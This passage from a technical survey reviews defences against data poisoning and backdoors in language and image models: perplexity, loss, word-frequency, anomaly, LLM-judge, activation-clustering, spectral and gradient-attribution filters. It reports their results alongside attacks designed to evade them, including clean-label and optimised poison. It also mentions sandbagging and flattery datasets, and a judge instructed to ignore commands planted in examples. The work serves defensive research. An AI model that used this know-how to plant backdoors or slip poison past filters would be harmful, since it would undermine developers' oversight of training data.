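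Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), who introduced the 100-example attack on T5 described earlier, also tested a defence of this kind in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the poisoned data for two epochs, or passes through the data, and then ranked all the examples by loss. Removing the 6.3% with the highest loss removed half of the poison. A model retrained on the remaining data misclassified 35.2% of the texts containing the trigger, compared with 92.8% without the defence. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 3.0%.

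These results depended heavily on when the researchers measured the loss. Before any fine-tuning, removing half of the poison required discarding 22.4% of the data. After six epochs, it required discarding 53.2%, slightly worse than deleting examples at random, because the model had by then learned the poison and its loss on the wrong answers was no longer high.

### Poison that looks more normal than clean data

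Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested both scores on an attack. They designed poisoned data that also raise a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, which gives developers a reason to use the data. They fine-tuned models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on data containing 2% to 10% poison. The benchmark score rose in all 30 configurations, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new inputs with the trigger.

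Each of the three tasks had its own trigger. For answering multiple-choice questions, the trigger was a change in the format of the answer options. For classifying the sentiment of tweets, it was a tweet about artificial intelligence. For answering harmless requests on sensitive subjects, it was a request about preventing self-harm or reducing the dangers of drug use.

Wu and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the inputs, and a model trained on the poisoned data for two epochs to measure the loss on the answers. In both tests, they compared equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples and treated high values as suspicious.

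| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC of perplexity | Poison caught by perplexity at 5% FPR | AUROC of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% | 0.029 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% | 0.000 |

Flagging 5% of the examples at random would have caught about 5% of the poison, so the perplexity filter did worse than chance on every task.

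The poisoned examples in the second task probably had low perplexity partly because they were generated texts about AI, which are usually tidier and easier to predict than the real tweets used as clean examples. The gap between clean and poisoned examples was much smaller in the multiple-choice task, where the trigger changed only the format. The perplexity score may therefore have partly measured the difference between generated and human writing, which would help less in a dataset where the clean examples are generated too.

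The table also shows that the kind of text can affect perplexity more than poisoning does. The median perplexity of clean tweets was almost ten times that of clean multiple-choice questions. A single threshold applied to a mixture of the two would mostly remove tweets, so each source needs its own.

The low loss is more surprising, because the poisoned answers were wrong. However, they followed a simple rule, such as labelling every text about AI as negative. A model can learn that rule faster than it learns to judge the sentiment of real tweets. The main experiments also used more poisoned examples, between about 270 and 1,000, compared with the 100 that Wan and colleagues used. After two epochs, the model predicted the attacker's answers better than the correct ones.

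### An AUROC of zero

An AUROC of 0.000 means that almost every poisoned example had a lower loss than almost every clean one. A detector that flagged low losses instead of high ones would have an AUROC of 1.000. Reversing a score always turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so the 0.029 for multiple-choice questions becomes 0.971. If you know whether poisoned examples have higher or lower losses than clean ones, only an AUROC near 0.5 is useless.

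Wu and colleagues note that filtering in the opposite direction might help, but a defender has to choose the direction without knowing what the poison looks like. Flagging high losses worked for Wan and colleagues after two epochs but would have failed completely here.

A two-sided test avoids the choice by flagging both extremes. To keep the FPR at 5%, it can flag only 2.5% of the clean examples at each end, so its thresholds must be stricter. The table shows the effect on a score with the same AUROC as perplexity on the tweets, assuming clean and poisoned scores follow bell curves of equal width.

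| Test at 5% FPR | Poison caught |
|---|---|
| One-sided, correct direction | 57% |
| Two-sided | 45% |
| One-sided, wrong direction | 0.03% |

The two-sided test catches 12 percentage points less of the poison than a one-sided test if the defender would have guessed the direction correctly, and 45 points more otherwise. That seems worthwhile for a defender who knows nothing about the attack. But it would hardly help with the perplexity of the multiple-choice questions, where it would catch about 6% of the poison under the same assumption.

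The test also removes some clean text with very low perplexity, which is often the fluent, standard prose that most developers want to keep. And it misses poison with scores in the middle of the clean range. Poison whose loss starts high and ends low must pass through that range during training, and an attacker can aim for it by optimising the text to be fluent.

### Counting words

A word-frequency filter compares the suspect data with a reference dataset. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used one that works as follows:

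1. Count how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in the reference dataset.
2. Divide the first count by the second. If a word never appears in the reference data, use 1 as its count there to avoid dividing by zero.
3. Flag the examples that contain words with unusually high ratios.

The scores depend on the whole collection, but the filter still removes examples individually. Draganov and colleagues set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 5% on a separate dataset. The filter then caught every example of a standard backdoor attack that inserts a made-up word, with no false positives. On another published dataset, whose suspicious content was about Israeli dishes, a stronger version of the filter caught nothing.

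The nutmeg prank from the first section shows why ordinary words are harder to catch than made-up ones. Suppose the company has about as many new recipes as old ones, and "nutmeg" appears in 40 of the old recipes and 70 of the new, including 30 from the prankster. The ratio of new to old is only 1.75, which a change of season could explain. A made-up word in the same 30 recipes would have a ratio of 30.

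The company could count pairs of words instead. If "picnic" and "nutmeg" appeared together in two old recipes and 32 new ones, the ratio would be 16. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, and many will have high ratios by chance. The company doesn't know which pair to look for, and the same problem limits statistical tests of a whole dataset.

### Anomaly detectors and LLM judges

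Text anomaly detectors learn what normal text looks like and flag whatever differs from it. This removes the need to choose a feature such as perplexity or word frequency in advance. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested three:

- **CVDD** learns a set of vectors that describe normal text and flags texts that lie far from them.
- **DATE** trains a model on exercises such as spotting replaced words, and flags texts on which the model does badly.
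- **SIK** converts a numerical representation of each text into a form in which isolated texts stand out.

The attack in this study was meant to make a fine-tuned model reveal questions that other contributors had submitted. With 50 poisoned examples, an outsider could recover 8.84% of one model's training questions almost word for word, up from 2.38%. The poisoned examples were about mathematics, like the rest of the data, and contained nothing harmful.

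The researchers tested each detector on the mixture of 100 poisoned and 5,040 benign examples mentioned in the first section, using the questions alone, the answers alone and both together, for nine settings in all. Five settings caught no poison. CVDD on the answers did best, with an F1 score of 0.378. It caught 38.8% of the poison, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. In some poisoned examples the "answer" was a maths question, which may be why CVDD did better on answers than on questions.

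The test setup also slightly favored the detectors, because the researchers set each one to flag 2% of the texts, close to the true share of poisoned texts, which a real defender would not know. However, they also removed duplicate texts before running the detectors. This may have discarded useful evidence of repetition, since the attack's requests followed a common template.

An LLM judge uses written rules that a training example should satisfy and needs no examples of normal text. The judge in this study checked whether an example served the intended task, answered the request, was safe, exposed no private information and did not try to get around safeguards. It was also instructed to ignore any commands inside the example, because an attacker could write poison that includes a command to approve it.

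The judge caught 4.1% of the poison, and only 1.7% of its flags were correct. Poison made up 1.9% of the data, so random flags would have done about as well. The judge's rules, if applied strictly, could have excluded examples in which the assistant wrote a question instead of solving one. They restricted the data to solving problems and said not to accept an example merely because it contained mathematics.

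Judges do much better when the poison is conspicuous. The judge used by Draganov and colleagues first looked for suspicious themes in 1,000 examples and then removed every example that matched one. It caught all of the poison that used the made-up word, at an FPR of 6.0%. Some of the false positives lacked the trigger but still contained bad behaviour. On a clean dataset, it flagged 7.8% of examples. Against the researchers' own attack, which a later section describes, even a judge that was told exactly how the attack worked caught less than 6% of the poison.

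### Predicting what the data will do

An example can satisfy every rule and still teach a model something bad. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, therefore tried to predict the effect of a dataset before training on it. They studied flawed data in general, without assuming an attacker. Their system estimates the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make a failure, such as deception or flattery, clearly more common. It combines four numbers:

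- how often that failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- how consistently the data push a model towards the failure, according to language models that search the dataset and report on it;
- the highest such rating for any failure, because bad data often cause several kinds of misbehaviour;
- how often the model already shows the failure.

The researchers tested the system on 426 combinations of model, dataset and failure, using models and datasets that were new to it. Its AUROC was 0.801. Leading language models given only a description and a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Without the two ratings based on the data, the system still scored 0.736, which means that much of its success came from information about which failures are common.

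Chen and colleagues use a language model as a classifier to filter individual examples. They give it the forecast, which describes which failures to look for and why. The classifier removes examples that show those failures, the system makes a new forecast for the remaining data, and the process repeats until no predicted risk exceeds that of benign data.

They compared this with the same classifier without a forecast. The test data contained 500 benign examples, 250 examples of business advice that flattered the user, and 250 examples of sandbagging, in which an assistant deliberately codes worse than it could. The forecast raised the F1 score from 0.66 to 0.75 and the share of sandbagging examples caught from 2% to 21%. Part of that gain came from the wording of the original instructions, which described flattery better than sandbagging. With neutral wording and no forecast, the classifier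 scored 0.68 and caught 9% of the sandbagging examples. Even the best version missed 79% of them, although they made up a quarter of the data.

The researchers then filtered 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, after checking that they passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. The forecast-directed filter removed 244 conversations, and the ordinary classifier removed 109. The researchers fine-tuned four models on the remaining conversations and tested them with multiple-choice questions. For three models, misaligned answers increased least with the forecast-directed filter. For the fourth, it tied with the ordinary classifier.

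Because the forecast-directed filter had removed more data, Chen and colleagues also deleted 244 conversations at random. The table shows the average percentage-point increase in misaligned answers after fine-tuning.

| Model | No filter | Forecast-directed filter | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

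For GPT-4.1, random removal worked better than the filter, and the researchers have no tested explanation. For a fourth model, the increase was close to zero with every method. Most of the differences are too small to matter much in practice. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the filter had no clear advantage over leaving the data unchanged.

UltraChat may contain little to remove. When Chen and colleagues replaced 10% of it with flattering business advice, the filter reduced the increase in misaligned answers by 26% on one model and 59% on another. None of these experiments involved a backdoor. A failure that appears only with a secret trigger would not show up in the tests the system learned to predict, so a backdoored dataset could look safe in this kind of forecast.

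### What each score assumes

| Score | Property it expects of poison | Poison without that property |
|---|---|---|
| High perplexity | Less predictable than clean text | Fluent texts about AI among real tweets |
| Word deletion | A few words that do not fit | An inserted sentence that reads naturally |
| High training loss | Answers that the model finds hard to predict | Wrong answers that follow a simple rule |
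| Word-frequency ratio | Words that are rare in the reference data | Common words in an unusual combination |
| Text anomaly detector | Text unlike most of the dataset | Maths exchanges in a maths dataset |
| LLM judge | Content that visibly breaks a stated rule | Harmless-looking exchanges on the right subject |
| Forecast-directed filter | A visible push towards a failure on the list | A failure that is not on the list |

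A defender can combine several scores, so an attacker has to avoid all of these properties at once. But each filter adds false alarms. Six independent filters with an FPR of 5% each would together flag about 26% of the clean data. To keep the combined FPR at 5%, each filter would have to flag less than 1% of the clean examples, and would then miss more of the poison.

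## Looking for poison in a model's representations and gradients

The scores in the previous section depend mostly on an example's text. A defender can also train a model on the suspect data and examine the representations and gradients that each example produces. Poison that reads like ordinary text may still stand out in these.

Suppose an attacker takes positive film reviews, adds a made-up signature to each and labels them negative. A classifier trained on data that includes these reviews labels an ordinary review negative because of words such as "dull", but a poisoned one because of the signature, which has to outweigh the praise. The two reviews get the same label for different reasons, so their representations (the vectors of internal activations that the model computes for them) may differ.

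Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested this attack and similar ones on images in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). In one experiment, they poisoned 10% of each class of handwritten digits and sorted each class into two groups. Sorting the raw images gave an F1 score of 15.8%, while sorting the trained model's activations gave nearly 100%. Training had created the separation, so a defender has to train a model on the poisoned data before this kind of detector can find the poison.

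### Sorting activations into two groups

Activation clustering, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed, has five steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through the model and record the activations of its last hidden layer.
3. Group the examples by label and compress each one's activations to 10 numbers.
4. Divide each group into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.
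5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

K-means returns two clusters even when the data are clean, so the method depends heavily on step 5. The most reliable check is to train a new model without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify that cluster's examples. The new model labels most genuine negative reviews as negative, but it labels the poisoned ones as positive. For each cluster, Chen and colleagues divided the number of examples that kept their label by the number that moved to the most common other label. Across ten classes, this ratio was at least 3.5 for clean data and at most 0.13 for poisoned data.

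A check that takes less computation is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so no threshold separated them completely.

Activation clustering found all or nearly all of the poison in handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews. But the poison made up 10% to 33% of the attacked class, far more than in most of the attacks in this report.

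### The direction of greatest variance

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, published a different method in the same month. It also starts by training a model on the suspect data. Then, for each label:

1. Compute the representation R(x) of every example x with that label.
2. Subtract the average representation, so that the data are centred on zero.
3. Find the top singular vector v, the direction along which the centred representations vary most.
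4. Give each example the score ((R(x) − average) · v)², the square of its distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. Their number is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.

Finally, the defender trains a new model from scratch on the remaining data.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 images with a small coloured mark and the wrong label. In eight main experiments, the method left at most 7 of the 500 poisoned images in the training set, and between 0 and 57 of the 250. After retraining, the attack success rate was within about one percentage point of the rate at which a clean model made the same mistake.

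The defender usually doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the method removes examples from every label. With ten labels, it removes about 15 images for every poisoned one, even if it catches all the poison. Losing that many images does little harm on CIFAR-10, but this ratio means that removal is very weak evidence that a particular image was poisoned.

### Why a small share disappears

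The method works only if the direction of greatest variance points towards the poison. Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with one label, and let Δ be the difference between the average clean and average poisoned representations. Tran and colleagues show that the covariance of the mixture is

(1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ,

where each Σ describes how one group varies around its own average. The last term adds variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the direction of Δ.

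Clean representations also vary, for reasons such as lighting or background colour. If they vary very little along Δ, the poison determines the top direction only when ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² exceeds the largest variance in the clean data. The distance between the two averages must therefore exceed 1/√(ε(1 − ε)) times the largest clean standard deviation.

The table compares this threshold with √(6/ε), the distance at which Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups almost completely. Their distance is larger because their proof allows for less favourable data.

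| Poisoned share | Needed to determine the top direction | Enough for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 11 |
| 1% | 10 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 77 |
| 250 in 100 million | 632 | 1,549 |

An example 32 standard deviations from the average would be obvious along the right direction. But the algorithm picks the direction with the most total variance, and a few extreme examples add less variance than the lighting differences among thousands of ordinary images.

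Measurements from one of the CIFAR-10 attacks fit the formula. Adding 500 poisoned car images to the 5,000 images labelled "cat" moved the average representation by 7.3 units, which implies that the cars were about 81 units from the cats. That distance is 5.6 times the largest clean standard deviation, above the threshold of 3.5 for that share of poison. If the distance stayed the same, fewer than about 170 cars would not be guaranteed to determine the top direction.

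Clustering has a similar limit because k-means searches for the split that removes the most variance. Cutting a bell-shaped group of clean examples in half removes 64% of the variance along the direction of the cut. Splitting off a small group of poisoned examples removes more only if they are very far from the clean ones.

Detection here depends on the poison's share of the examples with a given label. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images are 0.5% of the whole dataset but about 5% of the images with the attacker's label. Web pages and chat answers have no such labels. A defender could group the text by topic instead, but this helps only if most of the poison falls into one group.

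A large share of poisoned data doesn't help the defender if the poisoned and clean representations are close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images whose representations lie close to those of the class they imitate. The researchers mixed 100 of these images with 700 clean ones, told the detector which class was poisoned and had it flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images.

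### SPECTRE

SPECTRE, a 2021 detector, addresses cases where variation among clean examples hides the poison. It estimates how the clean data vary, then whitens the representations, rescaling them so that clean examples vary equally in every direction.

For example, suppose clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 in their most variable direction and 1 in the direction of the poison. If 125 poisoned examples lie 8 units from the mean of 5,000 clean ones, they raise the variance in the poison's direction from 1 to about 2.5. The most variable direction has a variance of 100, so spectral signatures would miss the poison. After whitening, the clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction, so the poison's direction stands out at about 2.5.

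The defender has to estimate the clean covariance from data that contain poison. An ordinary estimate would include the poison's own variance, and whitening would then shrink the signal. SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, which limits how far a small share of bad examples can distort the result. The full procedure for one label is:

1. Centre the representations and keep only their k most variable directions.
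2. Robustly estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples.
3. Subtract that mean and whiten the data with that covariance.
4. Score each whitened vector h by hᵀQh / tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I)/(‖S‖ − 1)) and S is the covariance of the whitened data.
5. Remove 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples, then retrain.

Q gives more weight to directions that still have unusually high variance after whitening. When α is 0, all directions count equally and the score is proportional to the squared length of h. When α is very large, only the top direction counts. The standard setting, α = 4, is a compromise between these extremes and helps when an attacker has spread the poison over several directions.

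The first step is necessary because robust estimation needs a lot of data. A network may produce representations with 4,096 dimensions, and 5,000 images are too few to estimate a covariance of that size. But if k is too small, the step may discard the direction of the poison. SPECTRE therefore tries many values of k and chooses the one with the highest average score.

Its developers compared it with spectral signatures on CIFAR-10, using a single altered pixel as the trigger. The table gives the attack success rate after retraining.

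| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures made the attack more successful. The method discarded clean images and left most of the poison, so the poisoned share rose.

Whitening makes a small share of poison easier to detect, but the variance the poison adds is still proportional to ε. With five poisoned examples instead of the 125 above, the variance in their direction would rise by only about 6%, and a small error in the estimated covariance could hide that increase.

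### Attacks that remove the separation

These detectors all assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's representations. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents two attacks designed to break this assumption without the attacker controlling training.

Their attacks keep the correct labels on some of the images that contain the trigger, so the model cannot fit the data by relying on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the rest of the image. The attacks also use weak, varied triggers in the training data, which keeps the poisoned examples from forming one compact group. A stronger trigger after deployment recovers some of the success lost by labelling those images correctly.

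Qi and colleagues compared these attacks with six standard ones on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 poisoned images with the attacker's label, which is 0.3% of the dataset and about 3% of the images with that label.

| Detector | Poison removed, six standard attacks | Poison removed, two adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Spectral signatures | 54% to 98% | 13% and 10% |
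| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 7% and 0% |

The adaptive attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time after SPECTRE and retraining, compared with 76.5% and 97.5% without any defence.

Even when one of the standard attacks used only 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 84% of them and cut the attack success rate from 69.7% to 8.7%. The adaptive attacks became much easier to detect at 1,000 poisoned images. To evade detection, an attacker therefore needs both a small budget and a design that suppresses the separation.

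Evading the detector also makes an attack less effective. For one of the adaptive attacks, SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison when no correctly labelled images contained the trigger. When 450 did, SPECTRE removed none of the poison, but the attack's success rate without a defence fell from 89.0% to 56.5%.

The poison in the adaptive attacks was still detectable in principle. Qi and colleagues found a difference between poisoned and clean images when they used their knowledge of which were which to draw the best straight boundary between them. A defender doesn't have that knowledge, so the difference may be of little use.

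### Planted features and natural ones

Even a perfect description of a model's representations would not show who put a feature there. If many honest customers send the recipe company Christmas recipes with cinnamon, the assistant will learn to recommend cinnamon when somebody mentions Christmas. It learned to recommend nutmeg for picnics in much the same way, and the only difference is that somebody planned the nutmeg.

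In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) illustrate this argument by pasting hats onto cats in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and leaving the labels correct. A classifier trained on the modified dataset tended to label any object wearing a hat as a cat. A photograph of a cat in a hat is plausible, so it is unclear why a detector should flag it. Unmodified ImageNet already contains a similar trigger, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball".

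Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that backdoor detection is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. This agrees with the theorem by Pichler and colleagues described earlier, but Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples instead of proving a result about hypothesis tests. They list the assumptions behind existing defences and a way to violate each one. Some defences rely on the trigger being small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Others rely on poison conflicting with what the model learns from clean data, but clean-label poison may not conflict with it.

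*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found triggers that work on models trained without poison, and compared activation clustering's silhouette scores for sets of images with and without these triggers. The scores overlapped, and many sets of purely clean images scored among the highest.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define g(k) as the model's average output on examples with a feature when k training examples contain it, and the feature's strength as g(k + 1) − g(k). If a feature is strong, one more training example containing it changes the model's output a lot. The assumption is attractive because successful attacks tend to satisfy it. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one.

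The researchers trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure strength without knowing the trigger. They recorded how including each image in training affected the output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another and removed the 10% of the dataset that appeared most often in these groups.

In eight experiments, accuracy on images with the trigger rose to between 83% and 85%, compared with 11% to 76% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by two or three percentage points. SPECTRE did much worse than in its developers' tests. In the six experiments that included SPECTRE, it raised accuracy on images with the trigger by at most 9 points, and in two of them by less than one point. SPECTRE's success evidently depends on the attack and the set-up.

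One experiment with 5% poison at first violated the new assumption, because half of the data already contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference. This gave the backdoor a strength of almost zero. Training on 30% of the data instead solved the problem. The amount of training required is a greater obstacle, because nobody can train 100,000 large language models to check one dataset.

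### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

Training-data attribution uses gradients to estimate the effect of each training example from a single trained model. The gradient of the loss on an example z, ∇ℓ(z), describes how that loss changes with each parameter. A training step on z moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction.

Let φ be a number that measures the behaviour under investigation, such as how probable the recipe assistant makes the word "nutmeg" in its answers about picnics. The gradient ∇φ describes which changes to the parameters would increase φ. If training on z moves the parameters in that direction, z probably contributed to the behaviour. An influence function makes this estimate precise:

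influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the total training loss changes as the parameters change. Including it accounts for how much the rest of the training data limits a change in the parameters. For a large model, H is too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it with methods such as EK-FAC, or leave it out and measure how closely the two gradients align.

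The formula requires φ. The recipe company can trace the nutmeg answers after customers complain about them, but before that it has no reason to measure nutmeg instead of cinnamon or salt. If the attacker's trigger is secret, the company can't produce an example of the bad behaviour to trace.

Knowing of a failure may not be enough to find the poison either. In *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li, Li and colleagues started from a single poisoned test image and found that even EK-FAC did not reliably identify the training examples responsible. They therefore altered the test image and calculated the influence scores again. The alterations consistently break the link between the image and the poison, so the influence of the poisoned training examples falls sharply, which identifies them. The method worked on three attacks against image models.

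### Emergent misalignment

Several studies from 2026 apply attribution to language models with a known failure called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or bad career advice, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The studies test whether gradients can link a training example to a behaviour that its text doesn't mention, though they involve no attacker.

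In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then collected ten answers to each of 44 questions, most of them about other subjects, and another model judged about 45% of the answers to be misaligned. The researchers used gradients from these answers to rank the training examples by influence, removed a fifth of the examples and trained again.

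| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The ranking clearly contains information, since removing the same number of examples had opposite effects depending on which ones were removed. But it achieved little as a defence. All the examples were bad, and training on a random 5% of them produced about as much misalignment as training on the full set, so a filter would have had to remove nearly all of them.

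Finding bad examples is also different from finding influential ones. In a dataset of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, identified the bad advice with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence scores. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

The rankings depended on the model. Rankings from two training runs of the same model with different random seeds had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was often only 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and sometimes negative for advice on careers and education. Paulo and colleagues found a smaller effect when they filtered OLMo's data with another model's scores.

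*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradients could be used to distinguish harmful examples from very similar harmless ones. It took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matching examples of secure code, and scored each example by the average similarity between its gradient and those of harmful answers the fine-tuned model had given to questions unrelated to programming.

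| Model | AUROC before fine-tuning on insecure code | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The result for Mistral is remarkable because the code and the harmful answers have almost no words in common. But a defender wants to find the bad examples before training on them, and the scores before training were close to guessing. Even Mistral's 0.865 is low for finding a small amount of poison. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, it corresponds to catching about 22% of the bad examples at an FPR of 1%, compared with under 3% for Qwen.

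The harmful answers also have to suit the model that computes the gradients. When Reddy and colleagues gave the fine-tuned Mistral model harmful answers from Qwen, its AUROC fell only to 0.832. When they gave Qwen harmful answers from Mistral, its AUROC fell from 0.604 to 0.247, so it usually ranked secure examples above insecure ones.

Reddy and colleagues explain that the older detectors in this section, activation clustering and spectral signatures, do not fit such data because they look for a compact group of examples with the same wrong label, and emergent misalignment has neither a label nor a trigger. Their own method compares gradients instead. It is fast enough for large datasets because it computes gradients only for the model's last four blocks of layers and compresses them. With eight processors, it handled all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about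 an hour.

They used these gradients to remove the fifth of Tulu 3 that aligned most closely with a collection of unsafe answers. Three small models trained on the rest were harder to jailbreak, meaning that an attack which adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request succeeded less often:

| Model | Full dataset | Filtered by gradients | Filtered by an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
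| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 37% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48% | 41% | 46% |

Here the gradients were useful before training, and they came from a smaller model that had not been fine-tuned on bad data. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the signal left by a general loss of safety transfers between models more easily than the signal left by emergent misalignment.

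The improvement required deleting about 188,000 examples, most of which looked harmless. Deleting 40% of the data for Llama instead of 20% brought the attack success rate back up to 39%. The filter also depends on a collection of recognisably unsafe answers. It probably wouldn't remove the prankster's potato salad, because a recommendation of nutmeg doesn't resemble any of them.

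## Small edits chosen by optimisation

Most of the poison in the last two sections came from attackers who didn't account for the detector. An attacker who knows how a developer filters data can instead search for examples that pass the filter and choose the ones that change the trained model the most.

Suppose the prankster learns that the recipe company rejects recipes with high perplexity. They write 10,000 recipes that pass and want to submit the thirty that would make the assistant recommend nutmeg most often. The only sure way to judge a set of thirty is to train a copy of the assistant on it, and there are about 4 × 10⁸⁷ possible sets.

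### Two nested optimisations

Let C be the clean data, Z the poison, and F the set of examples that the filter accepts. The attacker's problem is to

choose Z to maximise A(θ(Z)), where θ(Z) minimises the training loss on C and Z together,

while keeping Z to at most k examples, all of them in F. Here A measures how well a model with parameters θ(Z) serves the attacker, for instance by its attack success rate.

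Choosing poison by optimisation is a bilevel problem, in which the outer optimisation is the attacker's choice of poison and the inner one is the developer's training run. This is usually too hard to solve exactly, so attackers need a shortcut for predicting what training would do. To get past filters, they can also limit the size of their edits or the poison's perplexity. Each limit rules out some poison that might have worked better, so evading a filter tends to make an attack weaker or require more resources.

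### A guarantee for outlier removal

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) analyses how much damage any attack could do to a developer who removes outliers and then trains a simple two-class classifier. The attacker adds εn poisoned examples to n clean ones, knows both the data and the filter, and wants to raise the overall error rate without using a trigger. The filter keeps an example only if it is close enough to its class average, both in overall distance and along the line joining the two class averages.

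For any parameters θ, the loss after the worst possible attack is at most

(average loss on clean data) + ε × (highest loss of any example that the filter accepts).

The attacker chooses the poison before the developer trains the model. The formula reverses that order, which favours the attacker. It fixes the model and then assumes that all the poison sits at the worst accepted point. The bound therefore covers every attack, including unknown ones, and the defender can search for the θ that makes it lowest. If some model has an average loss of 0.02 on clean data and no accepted example can have a loss above 0.2, poison equal to 30% of the clean data can raise the loss to at most 0.08. With the loss function in this study, a misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the error rate is at most 8%.

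The bound is approximate. It assumes that the clean training data represent future data well, and that the filter removes nothing important from them.

Searching for the lowest bound also produces an attack. At each step, the algorithm finds the accepted example with the highest loss, adds it to the poison and adjusts the model. For the simple models in the study, this attack raises the training loss almost to the bound when the dataset is large, so the bound is not needlessly pessimistic.

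The table shows the results. In the last two rows, the filter had to estimate the class averages from the poisoned data.

| Dataset | Class averages from | Poison added | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | Clean data | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | Clean data | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| IMDB film reviews | Clean data | 3% | 12% | 23% |
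| Handwritten 1s and 7s | Poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | Poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% |

For the two image datasets, the bound certified that no attack on the clean-data filter could raise the error above 7% and 10% respectively. The film reviews were far easier to attack, even with only 750 poisoned reviews alongside 25,000 clean ones. The classifier represented each review by which of 89,527 words it contained, most of which reveal little about whether the reviewer liked the film. The filter restricted only the overall distance and one direction, so the attacker could vary the poisoned reviews widely in the other directions.

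Estimating the averages from poisoned data lets the attacker shift the filter. If an attacker adds poison equal to 30% of the clean data to one of two equal classes, the poison makes up 37.5% of that class and pulls its average more than a third of the way towards the poison. The filter then accepts examples that lay well outside its original limits. With 5% poison or less, the image datasets were still safe. A robust estimate of the average, like the one SPECTRE uses, is meant to limit this shift.

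### Attacks on the filters themselves

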